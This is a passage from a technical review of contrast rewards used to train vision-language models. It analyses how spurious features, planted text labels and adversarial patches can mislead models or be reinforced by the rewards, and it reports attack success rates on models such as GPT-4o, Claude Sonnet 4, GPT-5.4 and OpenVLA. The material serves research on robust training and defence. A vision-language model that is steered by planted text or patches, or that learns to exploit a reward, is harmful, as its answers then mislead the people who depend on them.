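To tell the two policies apart, we need to alter one feature without altering the other. A smaller mask is enough if the watermark and the tissue don't overlap. Otherwise someone has to edit the image. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) edits images to separate objects that often appear together. It uses commercial vision-language models and inpainting models, which redraw a chosen part of a picture, to create images without the usual combination. It then measures how much the tested model's judgement changes.

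As with any test, no finite set of alterations rules out every alternative, since two policies can always agree on the images tested and differ on some other one. In practice, a designer has to think of the plausible spurious features and vary those. Training also wouldn't necessarily produce the policy that uses the watermark. If two policies earn equal rewards, the reward gives neither an advantage, and which one emerges would depend on other things, such as what the model could already recognise before training.

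### When altering the image changes the answer

Tang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *SIVA-RL*, measured how often real answers survive such alterations. They took 200 questions from each of nine benchmarks and compared a model's answers with the original image and with three altered versions. One was entirely black and another hid random parts of the image. The third used PatchSwap, which overwrites some patches with patches from elsewhere in the same image. The model answered 906 of the 1,800 questions correctly with the original image. For those questions, the alterations had the following effects:

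| Alteration | Answer became wrong | Answer stayed right |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| Random mask | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| PatchSwap | 61.8% | 38.2% |

When altering the image makes a right answer wrong, the alteration may have removed the deciding fact, removed a spurious feature, or just confused the model. If the model samples its answers, the change may also be due to chance. A model that gets a question right 80% of the time would follow a right answer with a wrong one on 20% of repeats, even with the same image.

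An answer that stays right after the image is altered is equally ambiguous. Tang and colleagues point out that the alteration may have missed the evidence, the image may have contained the evidence twice, or the model may not have needed the image. The black image contains no evidence, so only the last explanation can apply to it. The model must therefore have kept about 292 of its 906 correct answers through the wording of the question, general knowledge or luck. The masks and swaps leave only five or six percentage points more answers unchanged than the black image does, so remaining visual evidence may explain relatively few of the stable answers.

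Tang and colleagues built a training method on this observation. For each training image, a frozen copy of the policy answers the question once with the original image and once with the altered one. If accuracy falls a lot with the altered image, a loss pushes the policy's predictions on the two images apart, up to a fixed margin. If accuracy hardly falls, another loss pulls the predictions together. Intermediate cases get little or no weight, and both losses apply only when the policy does well enough with the original image.

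This is more careful than assuming that a mask always removes the evidence, and it seems to help. Across two model sizes and two training algorithms, average accuracy on the nine benchmarks rose by 3.6 to 8.2 percentage points. In one set of tests on a three-billion-parameter model, adding the loss that pulls predictions together raised the average from 52.6% to 53.9%.

The method can still reinforce spurious behavior. If accuracy falls because PatchSwap covered a watermark, the method trains the policy to depend even more on that part of the image. If accuracy holds up because the policy answered from the question's wording, the method trains it to keep giving the same answer when the image changes. Tang and colleagues describe these outcomes as a practical way to choose a loss and say they do not certify grounding. The benchmark gains don't establish grounding either, because a spurious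 feature that works in training may also work on the benchmark.

### Needing the image without having to search it

The plots of labelled points from Ye and colleagues are a cleaner test because the program that draws them controls every fact. Each plot has two versions, which differ in one fact but come with the same question. One question is about the x-coordinate of the lowest point, K8. K8 is at (−1, −1) in the first version and (6, −1) in the second, so the right answer changes from −1 to 6. The scan example needed this kind of change.

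In some of the other pairs, a different point becomes the lowest. In the rest, the image changes but the right answer does not, which tests robustness. When the right answers differ, a policy that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer can't get both versions right.

Scoring both versions together is much stricter than scoring them separately. On plots with 20 points where the target switches, a seven-billion-parameter model answered 43 of 100 questions correctly before training, but got both versions right in only 13 of 50 pairs. After 100 steps of training on similar but less crowded plots, it answered 88 questions correctly and got both versions right in 39 pairs.

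Ye and colleagues also varied how much help the policy gets in finding the point. At the easiest level, an arrow marks the point. At the next, the question names it. At the hardest, the question gives only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate". The policy must read a coordinate from the image at every level, but with the arrow it doesn't have to search for the point.

They used tasks of the two easier kinds to find out what ordinary training on Geometry3K had taught a three-billion-parameter model. The figures are the changes, in percentage points, in the share of pairs with both answers right:

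| Images during training | Arrow marks the point | Question names the point |
|---|---|---|
| Real | +14.3 | +1.8 |
| Gray canvas | +13.8 | −2.8 |
| None | +10.8 | −1.3 |

The policy became better at reading a value from a place marked by an arrow, but hardly better at finding the place itself. Both tasks depend completely on the image, and every model scored zero on the pairs when the image was removed. A contrast that hides the whole image would therefore probably have been high for correct answers on both tasks, and would not have shown which skill the policy had learned. The arrow points to the right place, so it isn't a spurious feature, but it lets an answer depend on the image without the policy doing the visual work the designer intended.

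A rising benchmark score can hide a decline in grounding. In two longer training runs of 400 steps on Geometry3K, with real images and a trainable image encoder, accuracy on the benchmark rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but pair accuracy on the task with named points fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. These experiments used rewards for correctness and formatting only, so they don't show whether a contrast reward would have prevented the decline or added to it.

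Similarly, the reward did not reveal that training with captions in the prompt produced a smaller gain. Policies trained with and without captions both ended up earning 97% to 99% of the available correctness reward. But on new 20-point plots, the policies trained with captions scored only 61% to 66% even when given captions, while those trained without them scored 73% to 76% from the image alone. The policies trained with captions had learned to rely on them, and captions alone were often enough to answer correctly on the training plots but were much less useful on more crowded ones.

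### Spurious features in current models

A policy starts this training as a vision-language model that has already learned which things tend to appear together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy correlates strongly with how often the relevant concepts occurred together in its training data. The correlation also holds for the question-answering accuracy of larger models built on CLIP.

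*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) measured the problem more directly, starting with questions about real images that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o had answered wrongly. Human and model annotators picked out errors that seemed to come from spurious correlations, and tests on synthetic images checked whether the suspected feature was responsible. The benchmark has 1,364 questions covering 124 types of spurious correlation, with one realistic and ten synthetic questions for each type. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly.

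That figure shows that many different spurious features can mislead a range of models, and that these features occur in ordinary images without an attacker. It does not mean that models rely on spurious features 63% of the time. The benchmark consists of cases chosen because a strong model had failed on them, and newer models may do better.

Fine-tuning on the synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement carried over to types of correlation the model had not seen in training. Training can therefore reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. But those examples were designed to break the link between the spurious feature and the answer, and hiding part of an ordinary image does not break that link.

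The COCO photographs that CED uses for training have the same problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that objects in COCO frequently appear against characteristic backgrounds, and that models can learn to associate an object with its background instead of with its own features. CED's evidence boxes usually contain some of that background, so removing a boat also removes the water immediately around it. A policy that recognises boats partly by the water could earn a high margin, although control regions that also contain water would reduce it somewhat.

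### Rewarding sensitivity to the wrong evidence

None of the experiments above trains a model to be sensitive to evidence that the researchers know to be irrelevant. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, did this with text. Their models answer questions by writing search queries and reading the passages that come back. Their method, CIPO, rewards the model when its next piece of reasoning depends on the passages it has just retrieved:

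score = (1/m) · [ log p(next step | passages visible) − log p(next step | passages hidden) ]

Here m is the number of tokens in the next step. The score is the basic contrast per token, with passages in place of an image. The program hides the passages by blocking the model's attention to them. It standardises this score and the reward for the final answer separately, so that neither dominates because of its scale.

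Guo and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. They estimated how often its reasoning relied on passages that support the right answer and how often on irrelevant or misleading ones. They identified the supporting passages from existing annotations where available, and otherwise used a language model with manual checks. Answer quality is an F1 score from 0 to 100, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

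| Reward | Relies on supporting passages | Relies on irrelevant passages | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 18.6% | 12.4% | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to all passages only | 43.8% | 31.7% | 39.3 |
| Final answer + sensitivity to all passages | 55.2% | 10.6% | 45.6 |
| Final answer + sensitivity to random context | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38.2 |
| Final answer + sensitivity to supporting passages | 62.5% | 14.2% | 44.8 |
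| Final answer + sensitivity to irrelevant passages | 28.4% | 45.3% | 34.5 |

Rewarding sensitivity alone made the model use more of everything, including two and a half times as much irrelevant material. Adding a reward for correct final answers cut irrelevant use to 10.6%, slightly below its level without any sensitivity reward. A seven-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with irrelevant use at 11.3% under the final-answer reward alone, 28.9% under the sensitivity reward alone and 9.1% under both. This is good evidence that a final-answer reward can make a crude sensitivity reward much more selective.

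The bottom row shows the limits of that protection. When the sensitivity reward covered only irrelevant passages, the model relied on them 45.3% of the time, even though training still rewarded right answers. When the sensitivity reward covers all passages, the model can likely earn both rewards by using the helpful ones. When it covers only irrelevant passages, the two rewards likely conflict, and the correctness reward is not enough to keep the model from relying on those passages.

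It is less clear how much this hurt the answers. The score of 34.5 is slightly above the 33.6 for the final-answer reward alone, but that baseline may be too low. Its scores on each benchmark match those that Guo and colleagues list for Search-R1, an earlier search agent. Their comparison of training costs implies that the same model trained with GRPO scores about 40.7. Relative to that baseline, rewarding sensitivity to irrelevant passages lowered the score by about six points.

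Applying this result to images requires some caution, because retrieved passages and image regions differ in many ways, and nobody wrote these passages to exploit the reward. Images could be harder in one respect. The correctness reward can discourage a model from relying on irrelevant passages, since they often don't lead to the right answer, but it doesn't discourage relying on the watermark in the scan example, which leads to the right answer every time during training.

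## Text rendered in images

A written label can work the same way as the watermark in the scan example. A policy would have to learn what a watermark predicts from the training data, but a model that can read already associates the word "apple" with the fruit.

Researchers first studied this weakness in CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found many neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. OpenAI's announcement of the work described one that responds to a spider, the word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, and dollar signs could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Later layers receive similar signals from the word and the object, so CLIP can misclassify one as the other.

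Goh and colleagues measured the effect by writing a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs and counting how often CLIP's top answer became the target class. Writing "trash" changed 7.6% of the pixels and made CLIP classify 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. "Shark" worked on 62.2% of the photographs, and "meow", which targeted the Siamese cat class, worked on 46.5%. They compare this with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour.

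### How much accuracy newer models lose

A vision-language model adds a language model to the image encoder, so it could in principle work out that a note next to a clock doesn't describe the clock. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCAM* with 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. They made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the writing. The model had to choose between the object's name and the written word.

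*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe et al., 2025) introduced RIO-Bench, a benchmark that digitally adds words to photographs. The model has to choose which of four objects is present, and the added word is always one of the wrong options.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without misleading text (%) | With misleading text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SCAM | 99.5 | 96.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SCAM | 99.3 | 91.1 |
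| Gemma 3 27B | SCAM | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | SCAM | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | SCAM | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RIO-Bench | 96.1 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RIO-Bench | 96.9 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | RIO-Bench | 95.5 | 59.2 |

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Thinking with Deltas*, so at least some policies in this line of research have the weakness before training begins. Added words lower scores most when they are close in meaning to the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.5% when the added word came from a distant category and 58.0% when it came from a closely related one.

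The design of the attack can matter as much as the model. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 89.7% of questions correctly on SCAM's photographs, but only 17.1% on a benchmark where a vision-language model wrote misleading text tailored to each image. GPT-4.1-mini scored 99.1% and 54.8%, respectively.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the look or the meaning of the text causes the errors. Two models averaged 57.1% accuracy on 600 attacked images. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised the average to 64.6%. Deleting the text or changing its meaning, such as by replacing it with random letters, raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images. In a second experiment, words unrelated to the question had little influence, whether or not they matched the picture. The same label could therefore change the answer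 to one question about an image but have little effect on the answer to another.

SCAM suggests that larger models are usually more resistant, with Llama 3.2 Vision 90B as an exception, but this may not hold for harder tasks. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked models whether images were real photographs or AI-generated, and added text pointing to the wrong answer. On real photographs that the models had judged correctly, a file path containing a label for fake images changed GPT-5.4's answer 79.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5's 97.4% of the time. Random words changed their answers 6.7% and 8.9% of the time. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the two larger ones were generally easier to mislead than the smallest.

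The difference from SCAM may be due to how much information the picture gives the model. A clock is easy to recognise, but GPT-5.4 identified only 48.7% of the AI-generated images in the same test set without any added text. When a model is unsure from the picture alone, weak written evidence can determine its answer.

Lee and colleagues also compared each model's direct answers with its answers after reasoning. Reasoning made the attacks more successful in 42 of 48 comparisons, and in some transcripts the added text is cited as evidence. This matters for contrast rewards because policies trained with them usually write out their reasoning.

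### Where the effect arises

*Dyslexify* (2025) traces part of the effect to particular attention heads in CLIP's image encoder, which are small components that move information between parts of the image. These heads are in the later half of the layers and pass written words on to the vector CLIP uses to classify the whole image. Disabling them improved accuracy on attacked images by up to 22.06% and reduced it on ordinary images by less than 1%. *Textural or Textual* reports that representations of a word's spelling and its meaning compete earlier in the network.

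Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found such heads without labelled data. They pasted text at known positions into 1,280 images, sampled random directions in each head's output, and calculated how much attention to each patch of the image pushed the output in those directions. Each head then gets a score

text score = influence of text patches / (influence of text patches + influence of other patches)

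where both influences are averages per patch. By default, the method suppresses heads that score more than one standard deviation above the average for their layer. In one large version of CLIP, this raised accuracy on attacked photographs from 53.4% to 76.2% and cut the share of answers that named the written word from 42.0% to 14.4%.

The same approach hardly helped full vision-language models. For each of seven models, average accuracy on attacked images rose by 0.0 to 1.7 percentage points. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues used a cruder intervention for these models, setting the heads' output to zero instead of redirecting their attention. Another is that the language model strongly influences whether the system relies on the text.

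An experiment by Waseda and colleagues supports the second explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images with misleading text, using a mixture of questions about objects and questions about text. Fine-tuning only the image encoder left accuracy on object questions about attacked images at 62.3%, slightly below where it started, while fine-tuning only the language model raised it to 98.5%. Training can therefore change how much a model relies on written words, and a contrast reward might weaken or strengthen that reliance.

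Models miss some text that people can read. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. At 512 × 512 pixels, people read both texts correctly in 96% of the images. Six recent commercial models read the outlined text in 80% to nearly 100% of the images, but the shaded text in at most 1%, even when the prompt explained where to look. At 64 × 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text 94% to 100% of the time.

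This would make it harder to screen training images for planted words. If the training program shrinks images before the policy sees them, a model that checks them at full size could miss a word that the policy reads clearly.

### A mug with a label

None of these experiments used a contrast reward, so applying their results to one is an inference. The following example illustrates this inference with invented probabilities.

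An image shows a mug with the word "mug" printed on its front, and the task is to name the object. One policy relies mainly on the word, while another relies on the handle, rim and body. The program hides the front of the mug, including the word, but leaves the handle and rim visible.

| | Label-reader | Shape-reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "mug", full image | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "mug", front hidden | 0.40 | 0.70 |
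| Score s | 0.87 | 0.31 |

Both answers are correct, but the model that reads the label scores almost three times as high as the model that recognizes the shape. The second model scores lower because the handle and the rim are still visible to it, which is the same problem as with the chart that shows each figure twice.

PAPO's estimate widens the gap between the label-reader and the shape-reader. If a random mask hid exactly this region, the formula as printed would give 0.51 for the label-reader and 0.05 for the shape-reader. Inverting the ratio would give 0.29 and 0.04. CED almost removes the gap because its gate saturates. If the region is CED's evidence region and the control regions have an average score of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the margins are 1.00 and 0.77. Both margins open the gate almost fully, and the rewards differ by only 0.02.

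ViDeR blacks out whatever each policy attended to most. For the shape-reader, that would probably include the handle and rim, so the shape-reader might score as well as the label-reader.

A policy that writes out its reasoning can also gain by quoting the label there. Suppose the probability of the quoted word falls from 0.90 to 0.01 when the label is hidden. That word alone then scores 4.50, about five times the label-reader's score for the final answer. PAPO would count the word, and CPPO probably would too, because the policy becomes less certain of the word when the label is hidden. CED would not count it by default, because it scores only the final answer.

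Correct labels can also change a model's answer in practice. Lee and colleagues took 100 images that each of two detectors had misjudged and added the right answer, "real" or "fake", as a label. This corrected 64% of one detector's errors and 61% of the other's. But random words also corrected 38% and 15%, so part of the effect didn't depend on the label's meaning. Much of this part came from the first detector, where random words corrected 74% of errors on real photographs but only 2% on fakes.

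### When the label is wrong

Now suppose the label on the mug reads "bowl". The label-reader answers "bowl" with probability 0.95, and the shape-reader still answers "mug". The wrong answer may depend on the label even more than the right one did, because nothing else in the picture supports it. If hiding the front of the mug lowers the probability of "bowl" to 0.10, s is 2.25.

PAPO's term rewards wrong answers too. In a group that contains both "bowl" and the correct answer, the correctness reward normally pushes "bowl" down much harder than PAPO's term pushes it up. But if the label-reader writes five responses, there is a 77% chance that all five say "bowl". In that case the correctness reward contributes nothing, and PAPO's term still pushes the wrong answer up.

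CPPO gives the wrong answer, "bowl", no reward because it doesn't score above its group's average. Under CED, "bowl" can receive at most 0.10 if its correctness score is zero, compared with about 1 for a right answer that depends on the evidence region. Standardisation can still magnify small reward differences when every response in the group is wrong.

ViDeR is the most exposed of the four because it uses agreement in place of correctness. If 30 of the 32 responses say "bowl", each earns at least 0.94 before any bonus, while a response that says "mug" earns less than 0.13 even with the largest possible bonus. The bonus is also likely to favour responses that rely on the label. In one example from Waseda and colleagues, an older model given an image of a computer monitor focused strongly on the added words "Remote Control" in its final layer. ViDeR would probably black out a label that received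 so much attention.

### When the label is outside the evidence region

CED behaves differently if the word "mug" is on a sticker on the table instead of on the mug. Removing the evidence region now leaves the sticker in place, so the label-reader loses little support. Suppose it loses 0.10, the same as for a typical control region. The reward then depends on whether one of the three control regions covers the sticker. The table is for a right answer with a correctness score of 1 and leaves out the cap on the reward.

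| Position of the label | Label-reader's margin | Label-reader's gate | Label-reader's reward | Shape-reader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the mug | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| On the table, outside every control region | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| On the table, inside one control region | −0.61 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 1.08 |

In the bottom row, the label-reader loses 0.87 when the program removes the control region with the sticker and 0.10 when it removes either of the other two. Removing the controls then has more effect than removing the evidence, so the label-reader gets none of the reward for being right. If the sticker reads "bowl", the wrong answer earns 0 when the controls miss the sticker and −0.06 when a control covers it.

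Each control region has the same area as the evidence region, so the controls would often cover the sticker when the object is large. If the evidence region takes up a fifth of the image and none of the regions overlap, the three controls cover three quarters of the rest of the image.

The middle row is less reliable than it looks. If the sticker is outside all four regions, removing any one of them has a similarly small effect, so chance differences determine the margin. The label-reader would then sometimes get almost the full gate and sometimes almost none.

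CED should therefore discourage reliance on notes next to the object, like those in SCAM, but it offers much less protection against notes stuck to the object itself. PAPO and CPPO mask at random, so they treat both placements the same way.

### When the text is the evidence

Penalizing a policy for reading text in an image would often be a mistake. A bar chart needs its axis numbers and store names, a geometry diagram may have its side lengths printed on it, and a road sign may contain only words. Such images are common in training sets for mathematics and science, and a policy that depends on their text is behaving as the designer intends and should receive a high s.

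Waseda and colleagues show what happens when training treats all text as a distraction. For each photograph, RIO-Bench has a question about an object and a question that requires reading, both with and without misleading text. They fine-tuned models on 16,000 examples, using either only object questions with misleading words or an equal mixture of object and reading questions. These are the results for Qwen3-VL:

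| Training | Object questions, misleading text (%) | Reading questions, no misleading text (%) | Reading questions, misleading text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Object questions only | 98.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Object and reading questions | 98.7 | 84.1 | 85.1 |

The model trained only on object questions was almost never misled by false labels, but it became much worse at reading. Training on the mixture gave the same protection without making reading worse, so a model can learn to use text selectively. It learned this from questions with known answers where the planted word was always wrong, and a contrast reward on ordinary images provides no such examples.

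Removing text at test time also reduces reading performance. The defence in *QuISE* replaces text that might influence the answer with irrelevant words, and accepts a new answer only if two different replacements lead to the same one. With this safeguard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80.5% of its performance on ordinary reading tasks. Deleting the text instead protected models slightly better against attacks, but they kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of their reading performance.

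A legitimate label differs from a planted one in that its text depends on what it describes. The number above a bar depends on the sales data, so it would have been 55 if the store had sold 55 units. The sticker on the mug would read "mug" whatever it was stuck to. Truth doesn't reliably distinguish them, because a planted label can be true and a legitimate one can contain a misprint. Position doesn't either, since both can be on the object.

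Whether the label is misleading depends on the question. If someone asks what word is printed on the mug, "bowl" is the right answer and the label is the best evidence for it, but the same label is misleading if they ask what the object is. A researcher can test whether a policy makes this distinction by changing the label and keeping the object. Only the answer to the first question should change.

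This test works for a mug because its shape shows what it is. With a sealed can of tomato soup, the label is the only way to tell what is inside, and it is good evidence only if the manufacturer put it on that can. A photograph of a can of beans with a swapped soup label could be identical to a photograph of a real can of soup, and every contrast reward would then treat the two the same way.

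## Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small image region optimised to control a model's output. Unlike a word on a mug, which can mislead a model because the model can read, a patch doesn't have to mean anything to a person. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed list of categories. An attacker can print the patch and put it in a real scene.

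Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) explain in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* that a patch attack limits where the attacker can change pixels, but not by how much. This freedom is probably why a small region can dominate the output. A classifier combines evidence from the whole image, and an optimised pattern can push it towards a category much harder than any real object does. In one experiment, they placed a patch in the top-left corner of each of 50,000 photographs, usually away from the main object. The patches covered 8% of the image and made a standard classifier choose a randomly selected wrong category for 99.98% of the photographs.

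### Size, success and transfer

Patches also work on vision-language models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested patches of different sizes on OpenVLA, a vision-language model that controls a robot, with full access to the model's internals. The attack success rate was modest for patches covering up to 1% of the image, but reached 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%.

An attacker may not need access to the target model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimised a patch on OpenVLA and tried it on a related model, OpenVLA-oft-w. In simulation, the patch cut the share of tasks the second model completed from 98.25% to 5.75%. In the physical setting, the model still completed 40.25%. But making a robot fail is easier than making a model write a particular answer, because almost any disturbance is enough to cause failure.

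*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) optimised patches to work on any image. A patch made for one model also worked well on three others, but patches transferred less well to images from other datasets. Transfer also depends on how the target model was trained. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), success rates ranged from 40% to over 99% across classifiers of the type that many vision-language models use as image encoders.

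Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, attacked models using only their text outputs. They divided each image into 49 equal parts and altered at most four, or 8% of the image. On four open models from 2023, the attack raised the similarity between the output and the target text "Unknown" from 0.37–0.52 to 0.80–0.88. Similarity reached 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5. These scores don't measure how often the attack succeeded, and all of these models are now old. In most experiments, Ai and colleagues also limited the change to each pixel to about 6% of the brightness range, which made their patches much fainter than the 2017 kind.

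### Faint noise over the whole image

An attacker can change every pixel slightly instead of changing a small region a lot. When Ai and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same limit on how much each pixel could change, whole-image noise took about twice as many steps as the patches and worked less well. It needed a limit four times as high to match them. The patches' advantage may only apply to attackers who can't see inside the model. In another of their comparisons, the patches succeeded 81% of the time and whole-image noise 69%, but standard attacks with full access to the model succeeded 91% to 93% of the time.

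Contrast rewards respond differently to patches than to faint noise spread over the whole image. PAPO's random mask removes about 60% of such noise every time, but it might hide all of a small patch or none of it. CED removes regions of equal area, so the evidence region should contain about as much of the noise as each control region. Noise alone should therefore produce little evidence margin, but a patch could produce more because it can lie entirely inside one region.

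CPPO also rewards predictions that survive the mild changes Rezaei and colleagues make to the image. The patches made by Ai and colleagues kept between 74% and 93% of their original gain in similarity to the target text after similar changes (random rotation, smoothing or colour distortion). A prediction based on such a patch would therefore probably survive CPPO's changes too.

CPPO would penalise a correct response that relied on faint noise if a slight blur stopped the noise from working. *PRPO* (2026) describes a related check that measures "robust visual dependency" by comparing an image that has lost information with one that has kept it. Both checks could discourage reliance on fragile noise, but they protect less against a patch that survives mild changes.

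### What a random mask does to a patch

Blacking out a patch gives the same picture as blacking out that part of the clean image. When Ai and colleagues blacked out the parts they had chosen to attack, the output's similarity to the model's original answer was 0.91–0.93, and its similarity to the target text was 0.46–0.48. With the adversarial pattern in those parts, the figures were 0.54–0.56 and 0.84–0.87. Hiding the whole patch therefore undid most of the attack. This is good evidence that a full mask would make the answer a patch induces much less likely, although Ai and colleagues measured text similarity, not the probabilities a contrast reward uses.

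Random masks rarely hide a whole patch, however. Wang and colleagues divide the image into cells of 14 × 14 pixels and mask each one independently with a probability of 0.6. If an adversarial patch covers n cells exactly,

P(the mask hides at least part of the patch) = 1 − 0.4ⁿ

P(the mask hides the whole patch) = 0.6ⁿ

The mask has a 97% chance of hiding at least part of a patch that covers four cells, and a 13% chance of hiding all of it. Four cells make a square of 28 × 28 pixels, or 1.6% of a 224 × 224 image. If the patch isn't aligned with the grid, it can touch nine cells, and the chances become 99.97% and 1%. A patch covering 5% of the image would span at least 13 cells, so the mask would almost always hide part of it and almost never all of it.

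The contrast therefore depends on how much of the patch must stay visible for it to work. Suppose a patch gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.01 when the patch fails. The score s is then 4.50 when the patch fails and 0 when it still works. Averaged over random masks, s would be:

| Size of patch | Fails if the mask hides any of it | Fails if the mask hides more than half | Fails only if the mask hides all of it |
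|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 4 cells | 4.38 | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| 16 cells | 4.50 | 3.22 | 0.001 |

These calculations use invented probabilities and ignore that masking the rest of the image could make a partly visible patch stronger or weaker.

A patch that fails as soon as it is partly covered produces the largest contrast, which is rewarded as dependence on the image, even though such a patch is a poor attack in the real world. A better attack, which keeps working when mostly hidden, receives almost no reward.

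Real patches are probably in between. When Ai and colleagues limited their attack to one part of the image, similarity to the target was 0.63–0.68, compared with 0.80–0.88 for up to four parts. This suggests that an attack weakens gradually as less of its pattern remains, but they optimised each version for its own size, so a fragment of a larger patch could do worse.

CPPO's masks cover 80% of the cells, so they would hide at least part of a four-cell patch 99.8% of the time and all of it 41% of the time. Its other method keeps only a crop with 30% of the image, and whether this removes the patch depends heavily on the patch's position. If the crop is a square placed at random in a 224 × 224 pixel image, it completely removes a four-cell patch in the corner about 92% of the time, but keeps the whole patch about 87% of the time if it is in the centre. Methods that hide the whole image, such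 as PGPO and VIGIL, always hide the patch.

### When the patch makes every response wrong

Like the false label on the mug, a strong patch can make every response in a group wrong. PAPO's term then makes the wrong answer more likely, with nothing to counteract it. In the example above, there is a 59% chance that all five responses give the induced answer. If that answer is a single token and the patch stops working when the image is masked, the term is 84.5 with the ratio as printed, or 3.51 with it inverted.

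The version of PAPO that Wang and colleagues built on DAPO has some protection against this. DAPO retries up to 20 times to find groups that contain both right and wrong responses, and in those groups the correctness reward can discourage the induced answer.

If a patch instead pushed the model towards the right answer, it would work like the watermark in the scan example.

### Inside and outside the evidence region

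CED's scores depend on where the patch is. Suppose the task is to name an object, which is a mug, and a patch makes the policy answer "toaster" with probability 0.90 and "mug" with probability 0.05. If the patch is on the mug, removing the evidence region removes both the mug and the patch. The probability of "toaster" falls to 0.01, so its score s is 4.50. But the probability of "mug" might rise to 0.30, giving it a score of −1.79, because a coffee pot beside the removed region still suggests a mug.

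If the patch is elsewhere, removing the mug leaves the patch in place. Suppose support for "mug" then falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and support for "toaster" falls by 0.10. Removing a control region that contains the patch lowers "toaster" to 0.01 and raises "mug" to 0.90. Removing other control regions lowers support for either answer by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 when no control region contains the patch. The table assumes correctness scores of 1 for "mug" and 0 for "toaster", and leaves out the cap on the reward.

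| Position of the patch | Margin for "toaster" | Reward for "toaster" | Margin for "mug" | Reward for "mug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the evidence region | 1.00 | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Outside all four regions | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Inside one control region | −0.61 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

In the top row, the wrong answer, "toaster", gets a higher reward than the right one, "mug". The gate withholds almost all the credit for "mug" because that answer becomes more likely without the evidence region. In a group of four "toaster" responses and one "mug", standardising the rewards gives "mug" −2.0 and each "toaster" +0.5. CED would therefore reverse the direction of training, since the correctness reward alone would give "mug" +2.0 and each "toaster" −0.5.

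This failure is worse than *Evidence-RL*'s limit of 0.10 for wrong answers suggests, because that limit doesn't stop the gate from reducing the credit for a right answer. The failure depends on the patch suppressing the right answer so much that hiding the object increases support for that answer. If hiding the evidence region reduced support for "mug" as much as it did in the previous section, "mug" would keep most of its reward.

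A patch in a control region instead makes CED penalise the answer the patch induces. The margin is −0.61, the same as for the sticker on the table, although the patch has a much larger effect. When one of the three controls is unusual, the larger effect also increases the standard deviation, and the two increases cancel out.

Effective patches may often be inside the evidence region. Ai and colleagues chose the parts of the image where masking changed the output most, and these parts probably often include the main object. When they chose parts at random, similarity to the target fell from 0.80–0.88 to 0.67–0.74. But Subramanya and colleagues' experiments with corner patches show that a patch doesn't need to touch the object to work.

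Scores may also be less extreme in practice because *Evidence-RL* removes a region only after the image encoder has processed the whole image. By then, information from the patch may have spread to vectors outside the region, so overwriting the vectors at the patch's location would undo only part of its effect.

### Patches that attract or avoid attention

In ViDeR, Zhang and colleagues black out the 60% of the image that receives the most attention, so a patch that attracts attention can determine which part of the image the reward tests. A patch would stay visible only if it were in the least-attended 40%.

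A copied or induced token scores 0.82 out of a possible 1 if its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.01 when the program blacks out the whole patch. Attention to the patch also gives the token more weight in the response's average, and a patch that works on nearly every response also determines the outcome of the vote.

The patch could also reduce the bonus for a correct response. Hiding the patch along with the evidence might make the right answer more likely, and ViDeR counts any increase as zero. The correct response would keep its agreement reward but could get no bonus for using the image.

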